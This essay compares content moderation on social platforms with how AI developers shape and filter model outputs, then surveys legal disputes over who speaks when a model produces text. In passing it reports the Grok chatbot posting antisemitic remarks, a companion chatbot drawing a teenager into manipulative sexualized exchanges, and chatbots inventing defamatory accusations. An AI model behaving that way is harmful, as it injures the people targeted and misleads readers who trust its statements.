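# How moderating machine-generated speech differs from moderating human speech

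## How a user's post and a model's output are moderated

Content moderation means deciding, under stated rules, what content a service may display or produce, and enforcing those decisions. It developed on websites where people post comments, photographs and videos. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the companies that train AI models have taken on a similar task, setting rules for the text, images, audio and video that their models produce when a user asks. The two sets of rules overlap a good deal, and both prohibit hate speech and scams, for instance. The procedures for enforcing them differ more, which can be shown with a message telling people that they have won a prize and must pay a fee to collect it.

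### What happens to a post

A person writes the prize message and uploads it to Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not help write it and begins moderating it only when it is uploaded.

In Facebook's early years, people moderated posts by hand. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues were deleting posts in 2010 using a one-page checklist, and the site was growing too fast for them to keep up. Willner then began drafting "community standards", which eventually ran to hundreds of pages and took thousands of moderators to apply, most of them employed by outside vendors. Facebook also introduced classifiers, programs that score content for likely rule violations.

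*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms. According to the paper, human moderators mostly review edge cases and appeals, and increasingly label the examples used to train classifiers. Software is therefore likely to detect the prize message before any employee reads it. Other users can also flag it, since Meta lets anyone report content.

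Either software or a reviewer then applies a rule. Meta groups its responses into remove, reduce and inform. It says it removes harmful content that breaks its policies, limits the spread of problematic content that doesn't break them, and gives people extra context on some of the rest. A scam would be removed, while a misleading post that stays within the rules might remain online with a label or reach fewer people.

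In *Taking down violating content*, Meta promises to notify the author when it removes a post, do its best to name the part of the policy at issue, and briefly describe why it does not allow such content. Meta also counts strikes, and it may restrict or disable the account depending on the policy violated, the author's history and the number of strikes. An author who thinks Meta made a mistake can usually ask it to take another look.

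### What happens to an answer

Suppose the same person asks a chatbot to write the prize message. The developer, the company that trained the model and set its general behaviour, has already made several decisions that affect the answer, starting with the training data. Models learn from vast amounts of internet text, including hatred and falsehoods. Developers build separate AI systems to filter out the worst of it, and people must first label examples for those filters. Just Security cites a January 2023 TIME investigation, which reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had used an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of pieces of content, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. The work resembles that of a platform's outsourced moderators, but it helps build the product rather than police it.

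After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to shape how it answers and what it declines, a stage called post-training. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles, and human trainers review the models' responses and reinforce the better and safer ones. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave.

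A Meta reviewer can read a rule and compare a post with it. A developer's rules affect a model's answers less directly, because the model has to be trained to follow them, and training is imprecise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training may lag behind the written text and can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts it. OpenAI also has separate usage policies for the people who use its products. A platform's community standards don't need this division, because people write, or at least choose, everything the standards cover.

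The developer tests the model before release. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests Claude with clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. These tests can lead to changes in the product as well as the model. While preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Before the launch, it built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

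Many people use a model through a product built by another business, called an operator. The operator adds its own instructions, typically in a "system prompt" that the user may not see. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an airline that instructs its customer service assistant not to discuss the current weather. The airline probably wants to keep customers from taking a remark about the weather as authoritative advice on delays. A chatbot may therefore decline a question because of an operator's instructions, even if no safety rule covers it.

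Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes operators responsible for suitable safeguards in their own products, while Anthropic continues to monitor use of its models for violations. The company's *API safeguards tools* advises operators to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and suggests extra filters.

The company that develops a model sets the rules for which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives top priority to root rules, which nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that yield to context. OpenAI calls the operator a "developer", which can confuse readers who compare its documents with Anthropic's. Anthropic ranks itself, operators and users more loosely. It calls this ranking "not a strict hierarchy"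 because users have some entitlements that no operator can remove.

The request for a prize message arrives only at this point. Classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's output as the conversation happens. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular kind of violation. If one detects an apparent attempt to generate spam, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding.

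If no classifier intervenes, the model may still refuse, meaning that it declines all or part of a request. As an example of partial refusal, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes aiming to allow factual, historical and educational discussion of violence while leaving out detailed instructions that could help someone cause harm. A model could similarly explain how prize scams work but decline to draft one.

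Users do not always learn why they received less than they asked for. Under the constitution that Askell and Carlsmith largely wrote, Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about not helping. The wider product can fall short of that standard even when the model meets it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic promised in June 2026, after a backlash, to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

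Users can lose their accounts for repeated violations, as on Facebook. A warning usually comes first, and OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get round the safety systems among the possible causes. A user can therefore be penalized for content that was never produced, which is hard to do on a platform that counts strikes against posts. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context before deciding whether to revoke access. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That figure also includes bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so it is a poor measure of how often people ask for forbidden content. Both companies accept appeals against bans.

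### Judging content and shaping its source

Platforms and model developers both use written rules, classifiers, human reviewers and account sanctions, but they differ in how much they can influence content before it is produced. A platform judges posts that other people wrote. It can remove a post and discourage the author from writing another, but it cannot directly change what the author is inclined to write. A developer can do something close to that with a model, because its choices about data and post-training shape how the model responds, including to requests that nobody has made yet.

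Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for hosts, platforms and search engines. It lists training under "safety-by-design" and real-time detection and enforcement under "safety by operation". A social media company could use the second heading too, but it has no real equivalent of training for its human authors. Anthropic also says that the detailed templates for DSA reporting are "not always suitable" for a service like its Claude.ai chatbot, and that only some aspects of the service fall within the law's scope. A developer has an interest in saying so, but the mismatch is plausible, because a form that counts decisions about individual items has no obvious place to record a change in how a model tends to answer.

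Whether training counts as "moderation" depends partly on how the word is used. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* lists model training with classifiers and blocklists as a means of keeping harmful content off the company's services. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, also counted training as moderation, along with filters, restrictions on use, and decisions about hosting.

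Sites that host models are an unusual case because the upload is the model itself. In June 2022 a YouTuber published GPT-4Chan, a language model trained on posts from a far-right message board, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face eventually blocked the download but left the documentation and discussion in place. It had not trained the model and could not retrain it, but it could restrict access to it, as Facebook can with a bad post.

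### Four arrangements

The phrase "moderating AI content" covers several arrangements, which differ in who composes the content, who sees it and what the responsible company can control.

| Arrangement | Who composes the content | Who sees it | What the company can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts their own words | The person | Other users | The platform controls the post's display and reach |
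| A person posts machine-made content | A model, wholly or partly, at someone's request | Other users | The platform controls display and reach; the developer may have limited what the model would make |
| A model answers one person in private | A model | The person who asked | The developer, and often an operator, control how the model behaves and whether the answer appears |
| A model posts in public from its own account | A model | Other users | The company running the account controls what it publishes and has at least some control over the model |

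The main comparison is between a person who posts their own words and a model that answers one person in private. The two cases differ in both author and audience. Machine-made posts and public model accounts combine a machine author with a public audience, so they help show whether a difference in moderation comes from the author or the audience.

Platforms have mostly moderated AI-generated posts under the same rules as other posts. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 25 explicitly apply their existing content rules to AI-generated material, usually by adding a phrase to an existing rule. SoundCloud, for example, bans impersonation "including through artificial intelligence". Eighteen platforms ask users to disclose such material or label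 it themselves, and only five restrict it further on grounds such as ownership or quality. The study covers stated policies, which may differ from what platforms do in practice.

*Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) supports this practice in principle by arguing for a technology-neutral approach. *Generated Intelligence* (Branda, 2025) summarises that approach as applying existing rules consistently and focusing on the harm a post does rather than its origin. On that view, the prize message is a scam whether its author typed it or had a chatbot write it. Origin still matters for labels, but platforms define AI-generated content differently. Gao and colleagues quote TikTok's definition, which covers any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine-learning processes, and that of the art site Pixiv, which requires AI to have done all or most of the production.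 A drawing with a few AI retouches would meet TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's.

Public posting by a model is rarer in their data. Their clearest example is Quora, a question-and-answer site that publishes AI-generated answers to selected user questions. Readers see these answers among other people's posts, but Quora itself chose to have them generated, whatever the law may conclude about who is speaking.

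Content can also pass from one arrangement to another. A private answer becomes a machine-made post once the user publishes it, and the developer may then end up doing a platform's work. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists measures for this situation. The company can disable the sharing of specific content and remove posts from its forums, and it ranks what appears in a public "Explore" feed partly by recency and number of likes. Platforms can also take on a developer's work. Seventeen of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues examined offer their own generative AI tools, and 14 of those describe controls on what the tools produce or on how users may share it. Meta, for example, has built a chatbot into Facebook. A user who asks that chatbot for the prize message and then posts the result would go through both processes on the same site, first when making the request and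 then when publishing the post.

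## Who is speaking when a model produces text

A Facebook post accusing a publisher of running a subscription scam has an obvious author. Facebook can remove the post and penalize the account. The author can claim a right to free speech, and the publisher can sue the author if the accusation is false. In January 2026, someone in Germany searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". Google displayed an AI-generated summary saying the company was indeed known for dubious business practices. The person searching had only asked a question, and nobody at Google had written the answer.

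The speaker could be the user who asked, the company that built or deployed the model, the model itself, or no one. Each answer has different consequences for sanctions, speech rights and liability.

| Who is speaking | Who can face sanctions | Who holds speech rights | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user, through the account | The user, as someone writing with a tool | The user, above all after publishing the text |
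| The developer or operator | The company | The company, as author or editor | The company, as for its own statements |
| The model | No one in practice, though the company can retrain or withdraw the model | No one under current law | No one, unless the law passes responsibility to a person or company |
| No one | The company, as the maker of a product | No speaker, though readers may have a right to receive the text | The company, if the product is defective |

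Legal systems can combine these answers. In 2025 a US court let a plaintiff treat a chatbot as a product in a lawsuit but did not decide whether the chatbot's text was speech.

Treating the model as the speaker leaves an injured person with nobody to sue, because a model has no money and no legal personality. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, faced a similar problem under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt's *negligence* coverage, the court ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer, and the difficulty is working out which person. The case did not involve speech, but generated text raises the same difficulty.

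### Whether a model can assert anything

Philosophers have approached the question by asking whether a language model can assert anything. To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true and take responsibility for it. Whether a model can do that depends partly on whether its words mean anything.

One long-standing view is that words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something or follow the conventions of a language. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), accepts that a chatbot does neither and concludes that its output is literally meaningless. In Mallory's account, users make believe that the output has meaning, and they can still learn from it, much as they learn from a scientific instrument. Mandelkern and Linzen, by contrast, argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words may refer to things in the world even though the model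 has never encountered them. People can refer to a historical figure they know almost nothing about because they picked up the name from a community that already used it, and the text that trains a model has a similar history of use.

Fisher and colleagues argue that people must be able to interpret text from bots that act independently of their creators, because it can spread misinformation or hateful stereotypes. This harm is a good reason to moderate such text, but it doesn't show that anyone has asserted anything, since make-believe can mislead readers too.

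Text can be meaningful without being an assertion. In *AI Assertion* (2025), Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, though post-training for correctness may fix that. Current chatbots still fail the second, which Butlin and Viebahn derive from the fact that people can lose credibility or face blame for saying false things.

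Platform moderation relies on that social side when it counts strikes against an account. A developer can retrain a model after a bad answer, but this looks more like repairing a machine than penalizing a speaker. Retraining would look more like a penalty if the model had interests that it could set back. Whether models have such interests is disputed.

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne find strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modelled on the way children gradually learn to assert things. They reject Mallory's make-believe account and the idea that a chatbot asserts things on behalf of a human, as a spokesperson does.

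The idea that a model is its developer's spokesperson matters most for the law because it would make the developer the speaker. Its weakness is that a spokesperson normally delivers a message somebody chose, while a developer chooses how its model should generally behave but not the particular sentence a user receives. Courts can avoid much of this dispute by asking how a reasonable reader would understand the text and whose statement they would take it to be.

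### When the user publishes the answer

The case for treating the user as the speaker is strongest once the user has posted the text. *Moderating Synthetic Content*, by Fisher and colleagues, opens with an example based on an answer Google's AI Overviews gave in 2024, in which someone copies a model's advice to eat at least one small rock per day and the post goes viral. The person who posted the advice chose to show it to others. Someone who only asks Google what to eat makes no claim by receiving that answer.

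Gao and colleagues conclude that social media platforms' policies mostly hold the users who create and distribute AI-generated posts accountable for them, rather than the AI system. Eight platforms, including YouTube and TikTok, state that such posts count as user content.

This approach avoids having to prove who composed what. Fisher and colleagues note that platforms cannot reliably detect machine-made content, so a rule that depended on its origin would be hard to enforce. They also argue that people have an interest in expressing themselves with generative AI, as with earlier technologies, and that audiences have an interest in seeing the result. If users are responsible for what they post, it is reasonable to let them claim it as their own expression.

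Platforms accept more responsibility when they supply the generation tool. Gao and colleagues describe such platforms as "co-producers". Nine platforms automatically label output from their own tools when users post it, and LinkedIn and TikTok describe an extra safety check when users share it. Pinterest's terms for its business tools nevertheless make the user "solely responsible" for checking that the output is accurate and suitable to publish. Such a term can settle who is responsible between Pinterest and its customer, but it cannot by itself take away the rights of a third person whom the output harms.

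### Section 230 and information from "another"

Under US law, liability for user posts also depends first on who wrote them. Section 230, passed in 1996, says that an online service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta.

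Section 230 protects a service from liability for information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service can therefore lose its protection by helping to create the unlawful material, even if a user also helped. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site had required users to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect it for those questions.

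A generated answer fits this test badly. The user writes the prompt and thousands of other people wrote the training text, but the model produces the answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content, and so falls outside Section 230's protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it should not cover generative AI.

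Jess Miers argued the opposite in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Tools*. She said a model's output depends on third-party information, from the training data to the user's prompt, and resembles search features that courts already protect. The comparison has some precedent. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a Google search preview that ran together text about two legal cases, making it look as though a man had been accused of indecency with a child.

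The Google preview, however, consisted of words from someone else's page. A chatbot can invent an accusation, and it is then hard to name another provider as the source. The Section 230 defence is stronger if the model quotes a website accurately, or if the user dictated the accusation and asked only for better wording. The law might therefore protect some of a chatbot's answers and not others, depending on where the unlawful part came from. That would be much harder to apply than the rule for posts, where the service can usually identify the account responsible.

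The best-known US cases on chatbot answers did not settle who is speaking when a model produces text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because he could not show that the company was at fault. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned free speech and product liability.

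Developers could also find Section 230 less useful than platforms once did. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes an August 2026 decision in *California v. Meta*, which held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. According to Techdirt's *section 230* coverage, the judges treated the law as a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. The case concerned a platform, but a developer whose claim to Section 230 is contestable would have even more reason to worry about defending a long lawsuit before learning whether the law protects it.

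### Moderation as the company's own expression

Companies often want to be treated as the speaker when a government tries to regulate them, but not when someone sues them. For platforms, the two positions can be compatible because the user speaks through the post, while the platform speaks by deciding which posts to show.

The Supreme Court supported that second claim in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's. She drew on earlier cases about newspaper editors and parade organizers, who also choose among other people's messages. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower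 courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but raised a doubt about AI. If a platform tells a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what counts as hateful, a human being may not have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. She was discussing the removal of other people's posts, but her doubt applies at least as strongly to sentences that the model composes.

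A developer can plausibly argue that a model's output reflects the developer's editorial decisions. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain many choices about what a model should say. If a model declines to take sides on a political question because the developer wrote a rule requiring that, the answer looks like the result of an editorial decision. The argument is weaker when the model makes a false statement that no rule called for and that the developer was trying to prevent.

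A developer that claims its model's output as its own expression could also lose its Section 230 defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, and so were not the information from others that Section 230 protects. The ruling is controversial because it exposes platforms to claims over the display of user posts, which many lawyers had thought Section 230 barred. The conflict between claiming expression and claiming Section 230 protection is more direct for a developer. Its model wrote the words, so the developer cannot easily separate the content from the choice to present it.

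### Garcia and the listener's rights

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of intimate, sexualized exchanges with it. The company tried to claim speech protection without first proving that the chatbot was a speaker. It argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output, and it relied on precedents that protect books, films and video games from similar claims.

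In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company behind Character A.I. could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she declined, at that point in the case, to treat the chatbot's text as speech (Dobson Santiago, 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*). She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating the chatbot as a product for that purpose. Her order left open whether chatbot output can be speech, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled in January 2026.

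Dobson Santiago argues that the court should have considered the audience's rights first. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The recipients could rely on their own First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments sending the material had doubtful claims. The same reasoning could protect a person reading a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has no rights. Dobson Santiago also cites an appeals court's refusal to recognize free speech rights for Blackie the Talking Cat. That ruling left open whether a person who wanted to hear Blackie could have brought a claim.

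An advantage of the listener-rights view is that it doesn't depend on what a model is. A court has to decide only whether the model's output means something to the person reading it, not whether a newer model has become enough like a speaker. But almost everything a chatbot does reaches someone as words. If every rule about chatbots had to survive strict free speech review, companies could use their customers' rights to defeat ordinary consumer protection.

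On the product view, a chatbot is something a company designs and sells, and the company must make it reasonably safe. A claim that the company released a sexualized companion to minors without checking their ages concerns the design, so a court can uphold it without punishing an idea. Dobson Santiago accepts such claims and would apply free speech protection only when a claim targets the content. By February 2026, California courts had coordinated roughly a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability suits against OpenAI, so the distinction between design and content will probably matter well beyond *Garcia*.

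The distinction between product design and speech is hardest to apply to a chatbot's manner of talking. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever is written on it, but a companion chatbot that uses manipulative language to keep a lonely teenager engaged has a defect that consists largely of what it says. A rule against that defect is also a rule about speech, even if the defect is called "design". Age checks, warnings and limits on session length are easier to classify as product safety because they need not depend on the ideas in a conversation.

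Even a broad listener's right would not help users much when a model refuses to answer, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Such a right might prevent a state from banning certain answers, but it would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to provide them.

### German rulings on Google's AI answers

German courts have dealt more directly with whose statement a generated answer is. The search about the publisher led to a judgment by Munich's Regional Court I on 28 May 2026 (LG München I 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. The overviews linked the companies to unrelated businesses and included claims that they trapped customers in subscriptions.

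German law distinguishes a direct "interferer", who causes a violation, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts treat a conventional search engine as an indirect interferer, liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest violation. Google asked for the same treatment, but the court held Google directly responsible, a form of liability that does not depend on fault.

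The judges first noted that the overview began by answering "yes" and then organized its material under its own headings, including advice on what customers should do. It also made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The source listed first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. Because Google had introduced the AI system and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court attributed the overview's statements to Google.

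Google replied that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete claim on its own. A publisher is liable for such a headline even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The judges also refused to give AI summaries the special treatment that search engines receive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited search engines' duties because people could not sensibly use the internet without them, and because a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds. Neither reason applied well to AI summaries. People can search without them, and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint,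 but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* rightly emphasizes another part of the court's reasoning, the risk of leaving people without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody might be answerable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. This is a serious objection to saying that no one is speaking, at least where the law offers no other way to get compensation or a correction.

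The court's treatment of free speech differs sharply from the listener-rights argument. It accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression but gave that interest little weight, because an algorithm had generated the opinion, which did not express anyone's conviction. The court could therefore treat the overview as Google's statement when deciding liability, yet protect it less than a person's opinion.

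The court granted most of the publishers' requests and threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but its ruling is an interim injunction. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days later in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court found no trademark infringement. It held that Google did not steer the content of the answers or present them as its own commercial communication, and had only created the technical conditions for displaying other people's content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents this as the opposite of the Munich decision.

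The Berlin and Munich rulings do conflict, but less than that suggests. The trademark test in Berlin was whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, not whether it made a damaging statement. The Berlin answers also summarized comparisons already available on other websites, while the Munich overview added claims of its own. The courts do disagree about control. The Munich judges thought that designing and running the system gave Google enough influence over the text to be responsible for it. The Berlin judges, under the trademark test, did not think it amounted to steering what the text said.

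Other German decisions lean towards holding companies responsible. Vetrugno cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and calls the pattern "convergence", which is too strong given the Berlin judgment. Pfitzer (2026) reports a further case from Aachen in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and the Aachen court issued an interim ban on the false answers. The Federal Court of Justice may give more guidance, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal to it in an unfair-competition case.

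### Grok's posts from its own account

It is harder to regard the user as the speaker when a model posts publicly from its own account. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X and replies there when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and it apologized on 12 July. It blamed a change to code outside the underlying model, saying the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. The instructions involved told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

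Users contributed to some of these posts by provoking Grok, and other people's posts influenced its replies. But xAI wrote the instructions, ran the account and could change both. It had also merged with X earlier that year, so the same business controlled both the account and the platform. An ordinary user who posted such material would risk suspension. Suspending Grok might stop the posts, but it would do little as a penalty unless xAI also lost something. Changing the instructions and the system around the model was more useful.

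A few weeks later, a Hamburg court addressed responsibility for a different Grok post. On 6 August 2025, replying to a user, Grok listed organizations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding and said that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money and, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg* report, obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

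The order of 23 September, cited as LG Hamburg (2025), addresses the AI question in only a few sentences. The court held that machine authorship did not make the false statement lawful, because users would still take it as a factual claim, especially since Grok described its statements as fact-based. It held xAI responsible for the posts because xAI operated the account and, by presenting them there, had at least adopted them as its own. The order is a weak basis for a general rule because the court decided without an oral hearing and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

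Its reasoning also relies on the public account, which a private chatbot conversation lacks. The Munich judgment is broader in that respect, because the court treated an overview as Google's own statement even though Google generates it for a particular search and shows it to the person who searched.

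## Judging intent when a model wrote the text

The Hamburg court could prohibit Grok's claim about Campact without asking what anyone had meant by it, but many other rules about speech depend on what the speaker intended or knew. When a model wrote the text, whoever applies such a rule has to decide whose intent or knowledge to examine, or judge something else instead.

### Why intent matters when people speak

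The law on threats considers intent to avoid discouraging lawful speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making online threats unless the person at least consciously ignored the risk that others would find the messages threatening. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that, without this requirement, people who are unsure where the legal line falls or who fear a mistaken prosecution would censor themselves. Kagan accepted that the rule would protect some speech that the state could otherwise punish.

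US law lets people advocate law-breaking in general terms, but speech counts as incitement if it is intended to produce immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. Harassment often depends on a pattern. Someone may send one rude message in a moment of anger, but a fiftieth, sent after the recipient asked them to stop, suggests that they want to cause distress. The law also often distinguishes lies from mistakes.

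Platforms don't have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof, and they can remove a dangerous falsehood whatever its author believed. Intent still affects how moderators read a post and how severely they treat the account. They infer intent from the wording, the author's history and the audience. "Someone should burn that place down" is probably exaggeration in a review of a bad meal. It looks more like a call to violence if the place is a mosque, the author has already posted its address, and the readers are planning to gather outside. Moderators sometimes misjudge intent, especially when they miss irony or slang, but they are at least trying to work out what a person meant.

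A chatbot's private answer gives moderators less evidence of intent. The model chose the wording, the conversation history reveals more about the user than about the model, and the audience may be only the person who asked. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has intentions. Developers and courts have instead used the user's purpose, the developer's knowledge or carelessness, and the likely effect of the output.

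### Guessing the user's purpose

Some users make their purpose plain in the request. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who asks how to whittle a knife to kill their sister. Claude should help the first user but refuse the second, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the second user claims to have been joking. A moderator might treat a threat in an account's history similarly.

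Most people who plan harm don't announce it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other begins by asking how to light the charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

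OpenAI trained o3 to consider the intent behind a request when deciding whether to comply. Its answers therefore depended heavily on phrasing, which a careful wrongdoer can change and an honest person may not think about. Human moderators misread posts too, but they can often check a guess against replies and earlier posts, while a model may have only one sentence from a stranger.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when they evaluated their models. They had a model label each request as benign, malicious or "dual-use" (could be either), using only the text of the request. They acknowledge that these labels are subjective and that the labeller tended to call some ambiguous requests malicious. Their example is "exploit this buffer overflow", a request for help exploiting a common software flaw, which could come from a student, a security tester or a criminal. Users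 can state a purpose, but Claude usually cannot verify it. Anthropic reasons that a user who lies about it takes on some of the responsibility for any harm.

A user's purpose is easier to judge once the user has published the model's text. Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law to people who publish a model's output, because those people decide what to ask for and what to post. Someone who prompts a model for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, would meet the highest standard of fault in defamation law. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check a damaging claim before spreading it.

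Examining the user's intent doesn't help when the user wanted accurate information and the model supplied a falsehood. The user had no bad purpose, so anyone injured by the falsehood has to seek a remedy from the company behind the model.

### What the developer knew or should have known

The two main standards of fault in US defamation law are negligence and "actual malice", and neither requires a wish to cause harm. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. Actual malice, despite its name, means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is. The Supreme Court has required public officials to prove actual malice since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and it later extended the requirement to other public figures.

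In a case against a newspaper, lawyers can ask the reporter what she believed and read her messages to her editor. But usually nobody at an AI company sees a chatbot's answer before the user does.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, faced this problem when he sued OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), Riehl tried several times without success before ChatGPT invented a summary that linked Walters to embezzlement. Riehl found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

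Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, and the version he was using had no information as recent as the lawsuit. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damages. Either point was enough to defeat Walters's claim, but Cason also ruled on fault.

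Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew the system would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, making a developer liable for every false output however much care the developer took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, and he offered none.

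Walters was also a public figure. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he therefore needed clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require, that OpenAI knew the statements were false or knew it was probably spreading falsehoods. Calvert, in a commentary for the think tank AEI, quotes Judge Cason's finding that there was no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false.

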